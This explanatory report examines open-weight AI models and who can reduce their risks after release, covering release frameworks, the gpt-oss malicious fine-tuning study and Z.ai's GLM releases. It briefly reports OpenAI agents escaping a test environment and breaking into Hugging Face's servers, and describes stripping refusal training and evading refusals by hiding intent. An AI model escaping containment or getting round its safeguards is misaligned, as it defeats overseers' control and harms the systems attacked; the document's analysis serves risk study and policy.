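# Open-weight AI models: who can reduce the risks after release

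## What an open-weight release hands over, and to whom

An open-weight AI model is one whose weights anyone can download. The weights are the numbers, billions of them in a large model, that a developer adjusts during training and that determine how the model behaves. Anyone who has the weight files for a model such as Moonshot's Kimi K3, and a powerful enough computer, can run the model, change it and pass it on without telling the developer. Closed models such as Anthropic's Claude stay on their developer's servers, and customers use them over the internet.

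Developers, the companies that build on their models, hosting sites and legislators disagree about who should reduce the risks after the weights are released. Much of the disagreement is over facts about what each of them can see and do.

Most of the models here are foundation models, which a developer trains on broad data so that others can adapt them to many tasks. (EU law uses the term general-purpose AI models.) Companies usually adapt one by fine-tuning, which means training the finished model further on a smaller dataset to shift its weights towards the behaviour in the new examples. The result is a derivative of the original. *Risk Mitigation Strategies for the Open Foundation Model Value Chain*, by Srikumar, Chmielinski and Chang, points out that fine-tuning takes expertise and resources and can make a model either safer or less safe. The paper grew out of a 2024 workshop that the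 nonprofit Partnership on AI held with GitHub. The American telecoms company AT&T fine-tunes open models on its own data, and they then match or beat closed models on its particular tasks, according to Infostart's *Meginoghat a nagy AI-cégek egyeduralma?* (2026), which relays reporting by the Financial Times.

### Open weights and open source

People often call these models "open source", which usually overstates what the developer has released. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), a joint work of the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.ai, uses "open-weight" only for releases that leave out the training datasets and training pipeline. It places most of the strongest public models in that class. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compared sixteen notable open releases with the Open Source Initiative's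 definition and found that none included the account of the training data that the definition requires.

Openness comes in degrees. Srikumar and colleagues describe OLMo, from the research institute AI2, and Pythia, from the EleutherAI group, as more open than Meta's Llama 3 because they come with more components and fewer restrictions. Even when they are free to download, the strongest open models typically have licence limits that depend on the size of the user base, or on age or location. Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, holds more than two million of them, but the Open Source Initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* warns that public availability need not mean meaningful openness. Someone who has only the weights can run and alter the model but cannot look up what went into it.

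### The same model, hosted and self-run

When a bank buys access to a closed model to build an assistant for its customers, every question goes to the developer's servers, the model runs there, and the answer comes back. Most of the developer's control comes from having both texts on its machines, if only briefly. It can log the traffic, look for patterns of abuse, and check questions and answers with a classifier, a program that scores text for danger. It can also close the account behind any request. When someone finds a flaw, the developer changes the model on its own servers and all customers get the new version. If the flaw is bad enough, the developer can switch the model off.

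Anthropic used some of these powers in 2026 after it found that people had used Claude in ways that could support the development of biological weapons. It banned and reported the accounts and strengthened its safeguards based on the findings, according to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*.

Now suppose the bank downloads an open-weight model and runs it on its own computers. Its questions to the model stay on those computers. The bank can still log, filter and block them to suit its own customers, but nobody outside the bank can. That may be acceptable for a bank, but a fraudster who downloads the same files can also use the model without outside supervision.

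Many companies pay a third party to run an open-weight model for them. Srikumar and colleagues observe that this host may be able to monitor use much as the maker of an application can.

| | Closed model on its developer's service | Open-weight model on another company's service | Open-weight model on the user's own hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watch use | Developer | Host | User only |
| Filter requests and answers | Developer | Host | User, if it installs a filter |
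| Block an account | Developer | Host, though the customer can go elsewhere | Nobody outside |
| Ship a fix | Developer, to all customers | Host, to its own customers | User, if it adopts the new version |
| Withdraw the model | Developer | Host, from its own service | User only |

The safeguards that come with the files are those in the weights themselves, chiefly training that makes a model decline harmful requests. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), warns that people with access to the weights can often reverse this training easily.

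The contrast is less sharp than the table makes it look. Closed services also have weaknesses. Tse and colleagues note that customers have used developers' fine-tuning services to override the guardrails of hosted models, and that a developer sees only a small part of what its customers do with the answers. There are also good reasons to want a model that runs outside its developer's control. AISI lists privacy, because no data returns to the provider, and stability, because the provider cannot alter or retire a model that a business depends on.

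In the summer of 2026, OpenAI agents escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face's servers. The company tried to investigate with advanced closed models, but their safeguards classified the reverse engineering as an attempted exploit and blocked it, CBS News reports. Hugging Face then used open-weight models instead.

### Why a release cannot be undone

Weights are ordinary data, and a copy works as well as the original. A developer that regrets a release can delete its own download page and ask hosting platforms to do the same, but it cannot delete the copies people have already downloaded, or the derivatives they have made and published under other names. Tse and colleagues call release one-directional because a developer can open a closed model at any time but cannot close an open one. Releasing a safer version later does not solve the problem either, because anyone who prefers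 the old version can keep using it.

This makes the weeks before release unusually important, since the developer still holds every power in the table's first column. Z.ai used that period to test its model GLM-5.3 and widen access in stages. Tse and colleagues, who include Z.ai staff describing their own company's conduct, report that vetted security partners first tested the model in controlled settings, that Z.ai then widened access through its service, and that it released the weights only after the safety evaluations were complete. If a released model is found to cross a line that its developer considers unacceptable, the framework provides no way to recall it and relies on responses by the rest of the ecosystem.

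An open-weight release cannot be undone, but not everyone can make equal use of it. The largest open-weight models need substantial computing power and skill to run and fine-tune, so Tse and colleagues expect the risk of serious misuse at the frontier to come mainly from well-resourced actors. These requirements give only partial protection, because one capable team can remove a model's safeguards and publish the result, which people who could never have done the work themselves can then download.

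### The actors in the value chain

The value chain consists of all the actors between the making of a model and its use. Srikumar and colleagues' 2024 map of it is still useful, though some companies now hold different positions in the chain.

Training needs hardware, which Nvidia makes, and data, for which many developers draw on Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages. The upstream developer trains the model and releases the weights, as Meta did with Llama. A hosting platform, most often Hugging Face, distributes them. An adapter then modifies the model for some purpose, as the makers of Meditron did when they fine-tuned Llama for medicine. An application developer builds a model into a product. The German software company SAP, for example, replaced some of the most expensive models in its products with cheaper open-weight ones, according to Cybernews' *Open models promise cheaper AI.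 But can they keep it secure?* Distribution platforms such as Apple's App Store carry finished products to the public. Users come last, among them the 2,000 engineers whom the digital bank Revolut moved to Chinese open-weight models. At any stage, evaluators such as the nonprofit METR may test what the model can do.

Downstream developers are those who modify another's model or build a product on it, so the term covers both adapters and application developers. A deployer runs the model in a product or service for users. SAP is both a downstream developer and a deployer, and companies often have more than one role. AT&T adapts models, deploys them and uses them. Hugging Face stores models and also runs them. Amazon rents out computing power, and it became an upstream developer too when it released its first open-weight model in December 2026 (UA.News, *Amazon unveils open-weight AI model,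 Nvidia expands lineup*). Nvidia has its own family of models, Nemotron.

A closed developer tends to fill most of these roles itself. Srikumar and colleagues think this may simplify accountability while concentrating control and giving outsiders less visibility. With open weights, the roles are split among separate firms that may never have spoken to one another, and a duty can go undone because each firm assumes another has taken it on. That worry motivates Partnership on AI's proposal to assign particular safety tasks to particular actors.

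### Misuse, carelessness and unintended faults

How an actor can help reduce the risks depends on how the harm comes about. Public debate focuses mostly on deliberate misuse, where someone wants the harmful result and will remove whatever stands in the way. Researchers at the institute Epoch AI showed in October 2026 what an attacker might gain. They used GLM-5.3 to turn security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks on six releases, at roughly $1,000 each, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. Firefox's makers had published the fixes but not yet shipped them to users.

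Careless use involves no ill will. Srikumar and colleagues call it reckless use and trace it to misguided or uninformed actions. For example, a clinic might let patients use a general-purpose model without first testing it on medical questions. Better documentation can help here, because the clinic does not want to cause harm and would act on a warning. The same warning would not stop a fraudster, and may even suggest ways to misuse the model.

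Some harm comes from unintended faults that a reasonably careful company could miss. Tse and colleagues describe two ways this can happen. Fine-tuning on harmless, commonly used data can weaken a model's safety training without anyone noticing. And when many products share a few base models, an undiscovered flaw in one of those models, such as a bias or a security weakness, appears in every product built on it. Somebody must then find the flaw, and the fix must reach every downstream developer, each of whom is free to ignore it.

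Whether a fault counts as careless or accidental depends on what was known at the time. The first companies whose fine-tuning damaged a model's safeguards did so by accident, but a company that fine-tunes a model today without retesting it is careless.

### How widely businesses use open-weight models

Business use of open-weight models grew fast in the second half of 2026, but the size of the growth depends heavily on what one counts. The data company Databricks publishes an index of its customers' AI traffic. It has more than 10,000 customer organisations, according to Le Monde Informatique's *IA en entreprise* (2026). Blake (2026), in *Open-Weight AI Model Use Quadrupled in Enterprises*, reports the index's main result, which is that open-weight models' share of tokens (the small pieces of text in which providers measure use) rose from 7.3% in July to 30.9% in November. That comparison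 covers only models that Databricks itself hosts, so it includes companies renting open-weight models from a host who could monitor them, but not companies that run the files on their own machines.

Token counts also exaggerate how widely cheap models are used, because these models attract bulk work. The cloud company Vercel's *AI Gateway Production Index* (2026) reports that in June 2026 open-weight models handled 29% of the tokens that passed through its gateway but accounted for under 4% of the spending. Constellation Research's *Open-Weight Models Are Gaining Ground in Enterprise AI* (2026) reports that only about one in eight of Vercel's enterprise customers ran such a model in production that month. By 22 August, open-weight models' share of the gateway's tokens had reached 62%.

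Surveys suggest more limited adoption. Mozilla, which advocates open AI, found in September that 79% of developers used open models and 71% used closed ones, with half using both. It also found that open models reached production 12 percentage points less often. In the survey's July edition, closed models led open ones by 73% to 57% among large enterprises, according to Business Standard's *Open models match closed AI, but deployment remains real hurdle*. In late August, IT Brew's *Companies kick the tires on open-weight models amid AI cost crunches* still described open-weight models as "far from the norm" in enterprises.

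Companies are almost certainly moving toward open models. AT&T already runs about 40% of its AI workload on them and aims for 70% within a year. Revolut reports that switching cut its coding costs by 90%. In a survey by the consultancy Capgemini, 58% of the 259 executives who answered a question about their mix of models expected to use more open-weight AI (EconoTimes, *58% of Executives Asked About Model Portfolios Expect More Open-Weight AI Use*, 2026).

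### How far they trail the best closed models

How far open models lag behind the frontier matters for risk as well as for buyers. An open release adds less danger if a closed model that anyone can use already has the same dangerous ability, although the open release offers it without the closed developer's supervision. AISI treats the lag as time to prepare, when defenders can use the strongest closed models before similar abilities become available with fewer safeguards.

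In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured how many days open-weight models lag behind public closed models by finding when a closed model first reached the open-weight model's current score. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best from the United States, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Closed developers may have reached the same scores sooner with models they kept private, so the lag behind the strongest existing systems may be longer.

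The measured gap between closed and open-weight models depends heavily on the test. In October the testing firm Artificial Analysis (2026) rebuilt its general index so that 60% of it rests on questions or answers that developers cannot see, and the gap between the best closed and the best open-weight model grew from 3 points to 12. Hidden questions are harder to train for, which may explain part of the increase, but the firm also added new and harder tasks. The 12-point figure understated the gap for models people could download at the time, because it counted Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights Moonshot had not yet released. The best models with released weights scored 32, against 58 for the leader. Moonshot published the weights on 4 November, but by the end of the month the top closed score had risen again. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* gives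 65 points for Claude Fable 5.2 and 47 for Kimi K3.1 Pro.

For hacking ability, which bears most directly on misuse, two institutes got similar results from different models. AISI tested GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro in the summer and put open-weight models 4 to 7 months behind closed ones, down from the 6 to 10 months it had measured through most of 2025. In October, *Open-weight models trail closed models in cyber capabilities by 6–7 months* (Lee and Barry, 2026) reported that GLM-5.3 matched closed models from 6 to 7 months earlier. The lag may now be growing. Tom's Hardware reports an estimate of up to nine months for Chinese models in general, as American export rules cut their developers off from chips and closed developers make it harder to train new models on their models' outputs.

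## The view that the releasing developer must carry most of the burden

The argument for holding the upstream developer mainly responsible is that only the developer controls the model before release. It chooses the training data, tests the model before outsiders have the weights, and decides whether to publish them. Others can add precautions later, but only to their own copies. The bank in the earlier example can put a filter in front of its model, but the fraudster will not add one. A precaution that has to work on both copies must therefore be in the weights before release. If no such precaution exists, the only remaining option is to withhold the weights.

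Training data is the clearest case. Tse and colleagues consider measures at this stage uniquely durable because downstream users cannot reactivate an ability that the model never learned. In the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the developer Reflection says it kept malware source code, attackers' working methods and collections of exploits (programs that take advantage of a security flaw) out of its training data. If a model has already learned from such material, a downstream developer can only try to suppress the resulting abilities, and experiments on the durability of safeguards suggest that others can often restore them.

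Leaving data out has limits too. A user can supply the missing material in a document or through a search tool, and researchers cannot yet tell which training texts produce which abilities. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) report in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* that for gpt-oss, the open-weight model OpenAI released in 2025, the company filtered out hazardous biology text and cut several other biology datasets by about half. The model still did about as well on biology tests as o4-mini, a closed OpenAI model of similar general ability whose biology data OpenAI had not cut in this way. The researchers also read this result more hopefully, as a sign that attackers may not gain much quickly by feeding biology texts back in.

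A developer that cannot make a model safe enough through its training data can still decline to release it. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025), a report for the Brussels think tank Centre for Future Generations, argues that developers should release a model openly only when they have credible evidence that they can mitigate its risks. The researchers found no common standard for that decision, so one company could do minimal evaluation and publish a model that another would consider too dangerous to release.

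### How the Concordia AI and Z.ai framework sets thresholds

Tse and colleagues tried to set such a standard in a framework published in November 2026. They took the terms "red lines" (outcomes that nobody should accept) and "yellow lines" (early warnings) from a general framework that Concordia AI wrote with the Shanghai AI Laboratory. They then used four dimensions to judge how far short of those lines an open release has to stop.

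The deployment environment is where a model runs and under what oversight. The threat source is anyone or anything that could set off the harm, including accidents and faults in the model itself. For deliberate misuse, Tse and colleagues distinguish ordinary users who rely on ready-made tricks, skilled developers with a single machine, professional teams, and actors with resources comparable to the model developer's. Enabling capability is what the model can do that makes the harm possible, especially the abilities an attack needs to succeed. Societal resilience is how well a society can withstand and recover from the harm. It depends on such things as whether companies that make DNA to order check their customers' orders.

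The first three together give the exposure that a release creates, and the fourth gives how much society can absorb. A release crosses the threshold when it creates more exposure than society can absorb.

Suppose a closed model and an open one are equally good at writing exploits. The closed model's developer can filter requests and ban customers, so it may tolerate a fairly high level of ability. The open model reaches all four kinds of actor at once, in settings that nobody has specified, which makes the first two dimensions worse. Tse and colleagues also measure a closed model's capability as deployed, with its safeguards on, but an open model's capability as the most that a well-resourced actor could extract by fine-tuning. The open model therefore reaches the threshold at a lower level of measured ability.

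Releasing the weights can also increase resilience, because defenders get them too. According to the framework, this lowers the overall risk only if defences improve faster than attackers gain from the models.

The assessment places a model in one of three zones. In the green zone, the risk is broadly acceptable even for uncensored or maliciously fine-tuned versions, and the developer may publish the weights with ordinary documentation. In the yellow zone, the risk is tolerable only if the developer and hosting platforms mitigate it. The developer then opens access in stages, restricts it to vetted researchers or particular uses, or offers the model only through its own service while it evaluates a release. In the red zone, the developer suspends the release.

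Open and closed models differ most in the yellow zone. For a closed model, the general framework relies on identity checks, content filters and oversight of deployments. A developer that releases the weights loses all three and is left with only safety training, which may not last. On a strict reading, the developer of a yellow-zone model should not complete its staged release until better safeguards or better-prepared defenders have moved the model into the green zone.

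The framework gives no numbers, and Tse and colleagues recommend judging the four dimensions together rather than testing each separately, so two conscientious developers could put the same model in different zones. This is a weakness because the scheme relies so heavily on the developer's own decision. The framework also covers only misuse and accidents. Tse and colleagues left out loss of control over AI systems because they found no substantial evidence that open release makes it worse.

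### Worst-case testing and the gpt-oss study

To apply such a threshold, a developer has to estimate how dangerous other people could make its model. Developers of open-weight models had mostly reported how often the released version refused unsafe requests. Wallace and colleagues, who worked at OpenAI, objected that a determined attacker would modify that version. Before gpt-oss was released, they tried to make it as dangerous as they could, a method they call malicious fine-tuning.

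They assumed an attacker with technical expertise, good training infrastructure and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, who could not train a comparable model from scratch. They used OpenAI's own tools for reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens the behavior that earns a reward. Rewarding the model for complying with unsafe requests brought its refusals close to zero while preserving its general abilities.

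They then trained it in biology and cybersecurity. For biology, they gave it a web browser, datasets that drew on expert knowledge, and laboratory protocols with errors that another model had inserted for it to find. For cybersecurity, they trained it on 264 "capture the flag" challenges, in which the solver has to break into a system and retrieve a hidden piece of text.

The study compared gpt-oss with OpenAI's closed model o3, which the company had already judged to be below "High" capability. In biology, a model reaches High when it gives novices meaningful extra help in creating known biological threats. The study also compared gpt-oss with three open-weight models, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking. This second comparison gives an estimate of gpt-oss's marginal risk, which is the risk that its release adds to what existing models and tools already make possible.

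The biology results show that testing only the released version can mislead. The released gpt-oss scored zero on a set of long-form questions about the stages of creating a biological threat because it refused to answer. After malicious fine-tuning, it beat the approximate expert baseline on those questions, though it still did worse than experts at finding errors in laboratory protocols. The fine-tuned model scored one point higher than o3 on one of the four biology benchmarks and lower on the other three. In separate tests with the nonprofit SecureBio, it scored about the same as o3 and roughly 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek R1 with browsing.

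In cybersecurity the extra training made little difference. The fine-tuned model stayed below o3, and in the simulated computer networks every model scored zero unless it received hints. Most failures came from general weaknesses, such as giving up too early or mishandling tools, rather than from a lack of hacking knowledge. OpenAI reports that its Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that gpt-oss had not reached High capability in either field, and the company released the model.

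The "worst case" here is the worst that one team achieved. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their training sets were small, that they used simple tools, and that they did not put back the hazardous documents OpenAI had filtered out. Most of their tests were harmless stand-ins for steps in an attack, so the scores do not directly measure how much a real attacker would gain. They also did not fine-tune the rival open models, so they underestimated those models' worst cases. This probably made gpt-oss look riskier by comparison, so it does little to weaken the finding that the marginal risk is small.

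METR (2025) reviewed the method before release and made 17 recommendations, of which OpenAI adopted nine. OpenAI fully implemented five of the six most urgent. The sixth was for clear criteria for High capability, which OpenAI did not publish. It told METR that it had set internal thresholds in advance for biology and chemistry, but would not share them. Outsiders can follow most of the experiment, but they don't know what score would have stopped the release. METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement and had to submit its account to OpenAI for approval, though it says OpenAI's review did not change its conclusions.

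Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, criticise OpenAI for judging gpt-oss against a standard that shifts with each release, and for doing so without external oversight. The complaint about oversight is a little too strong, given METR's review, but nobody asked METR whether OpenAI should release the model. The complaint about the standard is harder to answer, because if each release can be slightly more dangerous than the last, a series of acceptable increases can add up to a risk that no developer would have accepted in a single release. Wallace and colleagues give the same warning and advise developers to consider absolute risk as well.

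Competition makes this worse. Özcan and colleagues report that DeepSeek and Alibaba released models of similar ability within weeks of gpt-oss, without presenting comparable evaluations. Each such release raises the baseline against which later models are compared, so even a careful developer can truthfully report that its next model adds little to what is already available.

Tse and colleagues keep both parts of OpenAI's approach. They consider testing under adversarial fine-tuning necessary before release, and they scale the remaining scrutiny to how the model compares with closed ones. A model beyond the closed frontier would need the most intensive evaluation and an outside audit, while one well below it would need only simplified checks. They also want developers to retest after any material change in training or tools, and to review periodically whether the cumulative trend should change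 the threshold.

### GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3

Z.ai helped to write the framework. In the summer before it was published, the company released two models and handled them differently. GLM-5.2 came out with open weights on 16 June 2026. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) judged in its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model at the time, with hacking skills similar to those of Claude Opus 4.6, a closed model from February.

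The safety nonprofit SaferAI found that GLM-5.2 was only a few months behind leading closed models on cyber and biology tasks and refused none of the evaluation's offensive hacking or dual-use biology tasks. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI could not complete the hacking benchmark on it, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

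CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2's weights and ran them on its own servers, so it tested what any downloader would get. The model refused most of 30 hacking requests that had an openly malicious purpose, even when the testers used publicly known tricks to get around refusals. It never refused any of ten tasks that involved building exploits with no stated malicious purpose. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models in the comparison, though less often than other Chinese ones. Z.ai had evidently given the model some safety training, but a hacker could avoid most of its effect by not stating a malicious purpose.

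The same willingness made GLM-5.2 useful to defenders. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Hugging Face used it to investigate the break-in. An exploit looks much the same whether a defender or an attacker asks for it. Closed developers can check who their customers are, as OpenAI and Anthropic do for the models they consider most capable of hacking, but open-weight developers cannot. Training an open-weight model to refuse would not stop anyone able to undo that training. For serious misuse, the decision to release therefore matters more than the model's refusal rate.

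Z.ai used its control over the release of GLM-5.3 to stage it, letting vetted security partners test the model first. It announced the model on 14 August but held back the weights for two weeks, explaining that the model had become so good at finding and exploiting security flaws that the company wanted to test and strengthen its controls. Z.ai was already selling subscriptions to the model during the delay, according to the news analysis *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. The weights have been on Hugging Face since 28 August (Cornelißen, 2026, *GLM-5.3*).

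Z.ai publicly justified delaying an open release on safety grounds. A Concordia AI researcher said that, as far as they knew, no Chinese developer had done this before, according to *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026). Z.ai said it had added systems to screen risky requests, monitoring of the model's work, and training to reject malicious tasks. Only the training is part of the weights, and Z.ai acknowledged that it would not be able to control how people modified or used the model after release.

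It is hard to tell what the two-week delay achieved. Z.ai's model card, the document that accompanies the weights, lists scores on sixteen capability benchmarks but no results from safety tests. Tse and colleagues present the release as an example of good practice, but do not give the evaluation results or the zone in which Z.ai placed the model. The delay gave the partners a short head start, but everyone, including attackers, could get the same weights when it ended.

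People disagreed about how much danger this created. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, warned three days after the announcement that open-weight models with hacking skills near the state of the art would probably make threats grow considerably faster. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts this warning with a joint American and British government test of a different open model, Kimi K3. On 41 tasks that involved attacking hardened software, Kimi K3 never managed to run code of its own choosing, the most serious outcome, while the best closed models did so on about 20 with their safeguards off. That result was reassuring about Kimi K3 in July, but it is less reassuring about GLM-5.3, which Epoch AI's researchers used to build working Firefox attacks in October.

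### Unforeseen modifications and the safety margin

Critics of the upstream view object that a developer cannot foresee every modification and so cannot reasonably be held responsible for all of them. Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3 provide good evidence for this objection. The company's model card, *GLM-5.3*, attributes every gain over GLM-5.2 to further training of the same base model. That training raised the score on ExploitBench, a test of building attacks from known flaws, from 24.4 to 54.4. On another exploitation test with 869 tasks, the number solved within six hours rose from 39 to 130.

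Z.ai had trained the model to find vulnerabilities, but it writes that the model's hacking ability developed faster than expected. The weights of GLM-5.2 had been public since June, so another organisation with similar skill and resources could have tried the same thing. Since Z.ai was surprised by the results of modifying its own model, it could hardly have predicted what others would do with the weights.

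Defenders of the upstream view can reply that a developer does not need to predict particular modifications. Many kinds of fine-tuning could lead to the same few dangerous abilities, so the developer can measure those abilities, allow for some improvement after release, and keep the released model well below the level it considers unacceptable. Tse and colleagues in effect recommend this when they set a lower threshold for open models.

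The reply is sound but incomplete, because someone still has to decide how large the margin should be. Wallace and colleagues got almost no improvement in hacking from fine-tuning gpt-oss, and none of the additional methods they tried added more than four percentage points. A developer that based its margin on their result would have been badly unprepared for GLM-5.2, whose ExploitBench score more than doubled in about two months. Differences between the two cases help explain the gap. Wallace and colleagues had a small set of challenges and a model that was still poor at long tasks in general, while Z.ai used a much broader training programme and had AI agents build many of the practice environments.

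Z.ai may also have had more resources than the attacker OpenAI imagined. A developer might decide to ignore modifiers as capable as itself, reasoning that they could train a dangerous model anyway. That is reasonable for a well-funded government that would keep the result secret, but less reasonable for a company that publishes its improved model, because everyone else can then download it. METR points out that the gpt-oss study did not cover a biology start-up that does major retraining and then releases the new weights for others to build on.

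If a developer is about to put a model through another large round of training, it can reduce the uncertainty by waiting for the result before publishing. That result is probably the best available evidence of what others could get from the same weights. Z.ai would have learned a good deal about GLM-5.2 this way, but waiting would have delayed a model that Hugging Face needed, and rivals could have published similar models in the meantime. A wide safety margin is certain to have drawbacks for the careful developer and its users, and how much safety it adds depends partly on what other developers do.

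Even a generous margin mainly guards against serious misuse, where the dangerous abilities are few enough to list and test. It does little to protect patients whose clinic lets them use a general-purpose model without checking its medical answers. The developer does not know that the clinic exists, whom it treats or how it has changed the model, and a low score for hacking or weapons knowledge does not indicate whether the medical advice is sound. Tse and colleagues accept that a developer's internal controls do not reach the people who fine-tune, host or redeploy its model, and want those people to have their own risk processes. They leave open who is responsible when someone modifies a model for harmful purposes after release.

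## The view that those who modify and deploy the model must carry it

Some people think downstream developers and deployers should carry most of the burden of reducing risks. They point to cases like a clinic that uses a model, since the clinic knows its patients and decides whether a doctor reads the model's answers. They argue that a model does harm mainly through what someone has connected it to, and that whoever connected it usually had the last good chance to prevent the harm.

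### Responsibility follows control

Suppose the bank from the earlier example builds two assistants on the same downloaded weights. One answers questions from the bank's public help pages, and the other can see customers' accounts and make payments. A trick that gets a silly answer from the first could get the second to send money out of a customer's account. The developer could not have learned what the bank would build by testing the weights before release. But the bank decided whether the second assistant could make payments, how large they could be, and whether an employee had to approve them.

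Dries Buytaert, who founded the web publishing system Drupal, generalized this kind of reasoning in the summer of 2026. In *Responsibility follows control*, an essay on his site dri.es, he points out that people decide what data a model can reach, which tools it can use and when it may act without approval. "Those choices determine whether harm is possible at all," he writes, and he argues that those who controlled them should answer for the harm.

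One of his examples is a coding agent, a program that lets a model write and run software. The model can generate a database command, but the command runs only if the agent, the computer and the database permit it. Similarly, a model that helps manage a website can propose deleting an article, but the people who set up the system decide whether the deletion goes through, whether an editor can reverse it and whether a record remains. Mazin Gilbert, who runs the Linux Foundation's Agentic AI Foundation, made a similar argument at a conference in Lisbon. Cybernews reports his view that a business must secure the whole system it deploys, whether the model is open or closed.

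Buytaert compares open weights with Drupal's code. Anyone can copy the code and run a fraudulent website on it, and the site's owner is responsible for the fraud. The Drupal project is responsible for what it controls, such as how it handles reports of security flaws. Its security team keeps a flaw private while it prepares a fix, then tells site owners to upgrade. The comparison slightly understates how hard AI models are to fix. A programmer can usually find and repair the faulty lines in Drupal, but nobody can yet correct a model's unwanted behavior by editing its weight file in the same way.

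More than a decade ago, Buytaert wanted regulators to approve software roughly as they approve drugs. He has dropped that idea because regulators approve a drug for particular uses, and a general-purpose AI model has too many uses for that. He now prefers the way American governments handle driving, where each rule applies to whoever controls a particular decision. Carmakers certify that their vehicles meet safety standards, drivers pass a test, and in many states a bar can be liable if it serves a visibly drunk customer who later hurts someone.

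Under Buytaert's scheme, model creators would still have to test their models and answer for the decision to release them. Distributors would have to maintain provenance, the record of where a model came from and who changed it. But publication would be the default, and the companies that build products would be responsible for most of the work of preventing everyday harm.

He would let a government block a release only on clear evidence that the release would make catastrophic harm much easier than closed models and other available tools already do, and that blocking it would meaningfully reduce that danger. By catastrophic harm he means mass casualties or something comparable. In July 2026 he had seen no public evidence that any open-weight model met the first condition, though he thought one eventually would.

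The second condition may be harder to meet, because blocking one release achieves little if developers in another country are about to publish similar weights.

### The July 2026 industry letter

Buytaert was writing during a political argument over open-weight models. US officials had considered measures that could restrict American companies' use of Chinese ones. On 24 July 2026, Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, Palantir and dozens of other companies replied with an open letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), which Microsoft hosts. According to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026), Google and OpenAI signed over the following weekend, although both offer mostly closed models, and Anthropic did not sign.

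By 3 August, Microsoft counted more than 270 signatories. They include chipmakers such as AMD, model developers such as Mistral, hosts such as Hugging Face, and companies that mainly use models, such as SAP, Uber and Siemens. Some signatories would therefore carry the burden of reducing downstream risks themselves.

The signatories concede that open weights bring "real and distinct risks", but they oppose prohibition. They argue that defenders need models comparable to those attackers use. Outside researchers can find weaknesses in open models, while closed models can fail in ways outsiders cannot detect. And if everyone depends on a few closed providers, a failure at one of them does more damage. The signatories want protections that respond to demonstrated harms, and they ask the government to invest in shared datasets, tools and evaluation frameworks.

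The letter's supporters say much less about who should reduce the risks. They praise the control that customers gain over their data and models, but don't commit those customers to taking any precautions. In *Open AI models gain industry support, but security commitments diverge*, Shivam distinguishes the broad demand that regulators leave open models alone from the harder promise to help secure them. Three days after the letter, Nvidia brought Microsoft, IBM, Adobe, SpaceX and more than 30 other companies into the Open Secure AI Alliance, which develops and shares open safety tools. Google and OpenAI had supported the letter but did not join the alliance.

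Microsoft has a clear commercial interest in this side of the debate. According to The Decoder's *Microsoft's open-weight AI push is so obviously an Azure play it hurts*, the company earns money by hosting models on its Azure cloud and improves its margins when it relies less on expensive models from OpenAI and Anthropic. Anthropic has the opposite interest, so the companies' motives do little to settle who is right.

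The two sides are also closer than the list of signatures suggests. Buytaert reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, denied wanting a ban. Amodei thinks that open-weight models benefit everyone as long as they lack dangerous capabilities, and that developers should have to test any model above a certain level of ability for safety, whether or not they release its weights. The remaining dispute is mostly about how to treat the few most capable models, and hardly concerns the bank's help-page assistant.

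### Liability and marginal risk

An older argument for the downstream view is that putting the burden upstream could discourage developers from releasing weights. Rishi Bommasani, Sayash Kapoor and colleagues made it in *Considerations for Governing Open Foundation Models* (2023), a policy brief for Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI. They considered a law that makes developers liable for content generated with their models or derivatives of them. The law would apply to open and closed developers alike, but a closed developer can lower its exposure by supervising its customers. An open developer's only dependable protection against liability for what strangers do with its model is not to publish the weights.

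This is a good argument against making developers liable for everything that anyone does with their models. It is weaker against a narrower rule, such as liability for releasing a model without competent testing, because developers can comply by testing competently. Legislators can also place separate legal duties on those who modify a model.

The Stanford researchers also thought that critics had not shown how much danger open models add. Kapoor and colleagues developed this into a test of marginal risk in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), which the blog AI Snake Oil summarises. They believed that people disagreed about openness largely because their claims were imprecise. Their test requires an analyst to name a specific threat, then establish how serious it already is without open models and what defences exist. The next step is to look for evidence of what open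 models add to the threat and consider how easily defenders could cope with the increase. The analyst must also state the assumptions and uncertainties.

Phishing emails, for example, trick people into giving up passwords or money. An open model may help fraudsters write better ones, but they could already write convincing emails without it, and closed models can draft them too. Each email must still get past the mail provider's filter and the recipient's suspicion, and any payment must pass the bank's checks. If those defences can stop most of the extra fraud, strengthening them is more useful than restricting the model, and it also works against fraudsters who don't use AI.

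The test partly supports the downstream view because it draws attention to such defences, which the Stanford researchers call downstream choke points. But the mail provider and the bank protect the fraudster's targets and did not deploy the fraudster's model. The example is therefore a reason to put less of the burden on the developer, but not a reason to put more of it on deployers.

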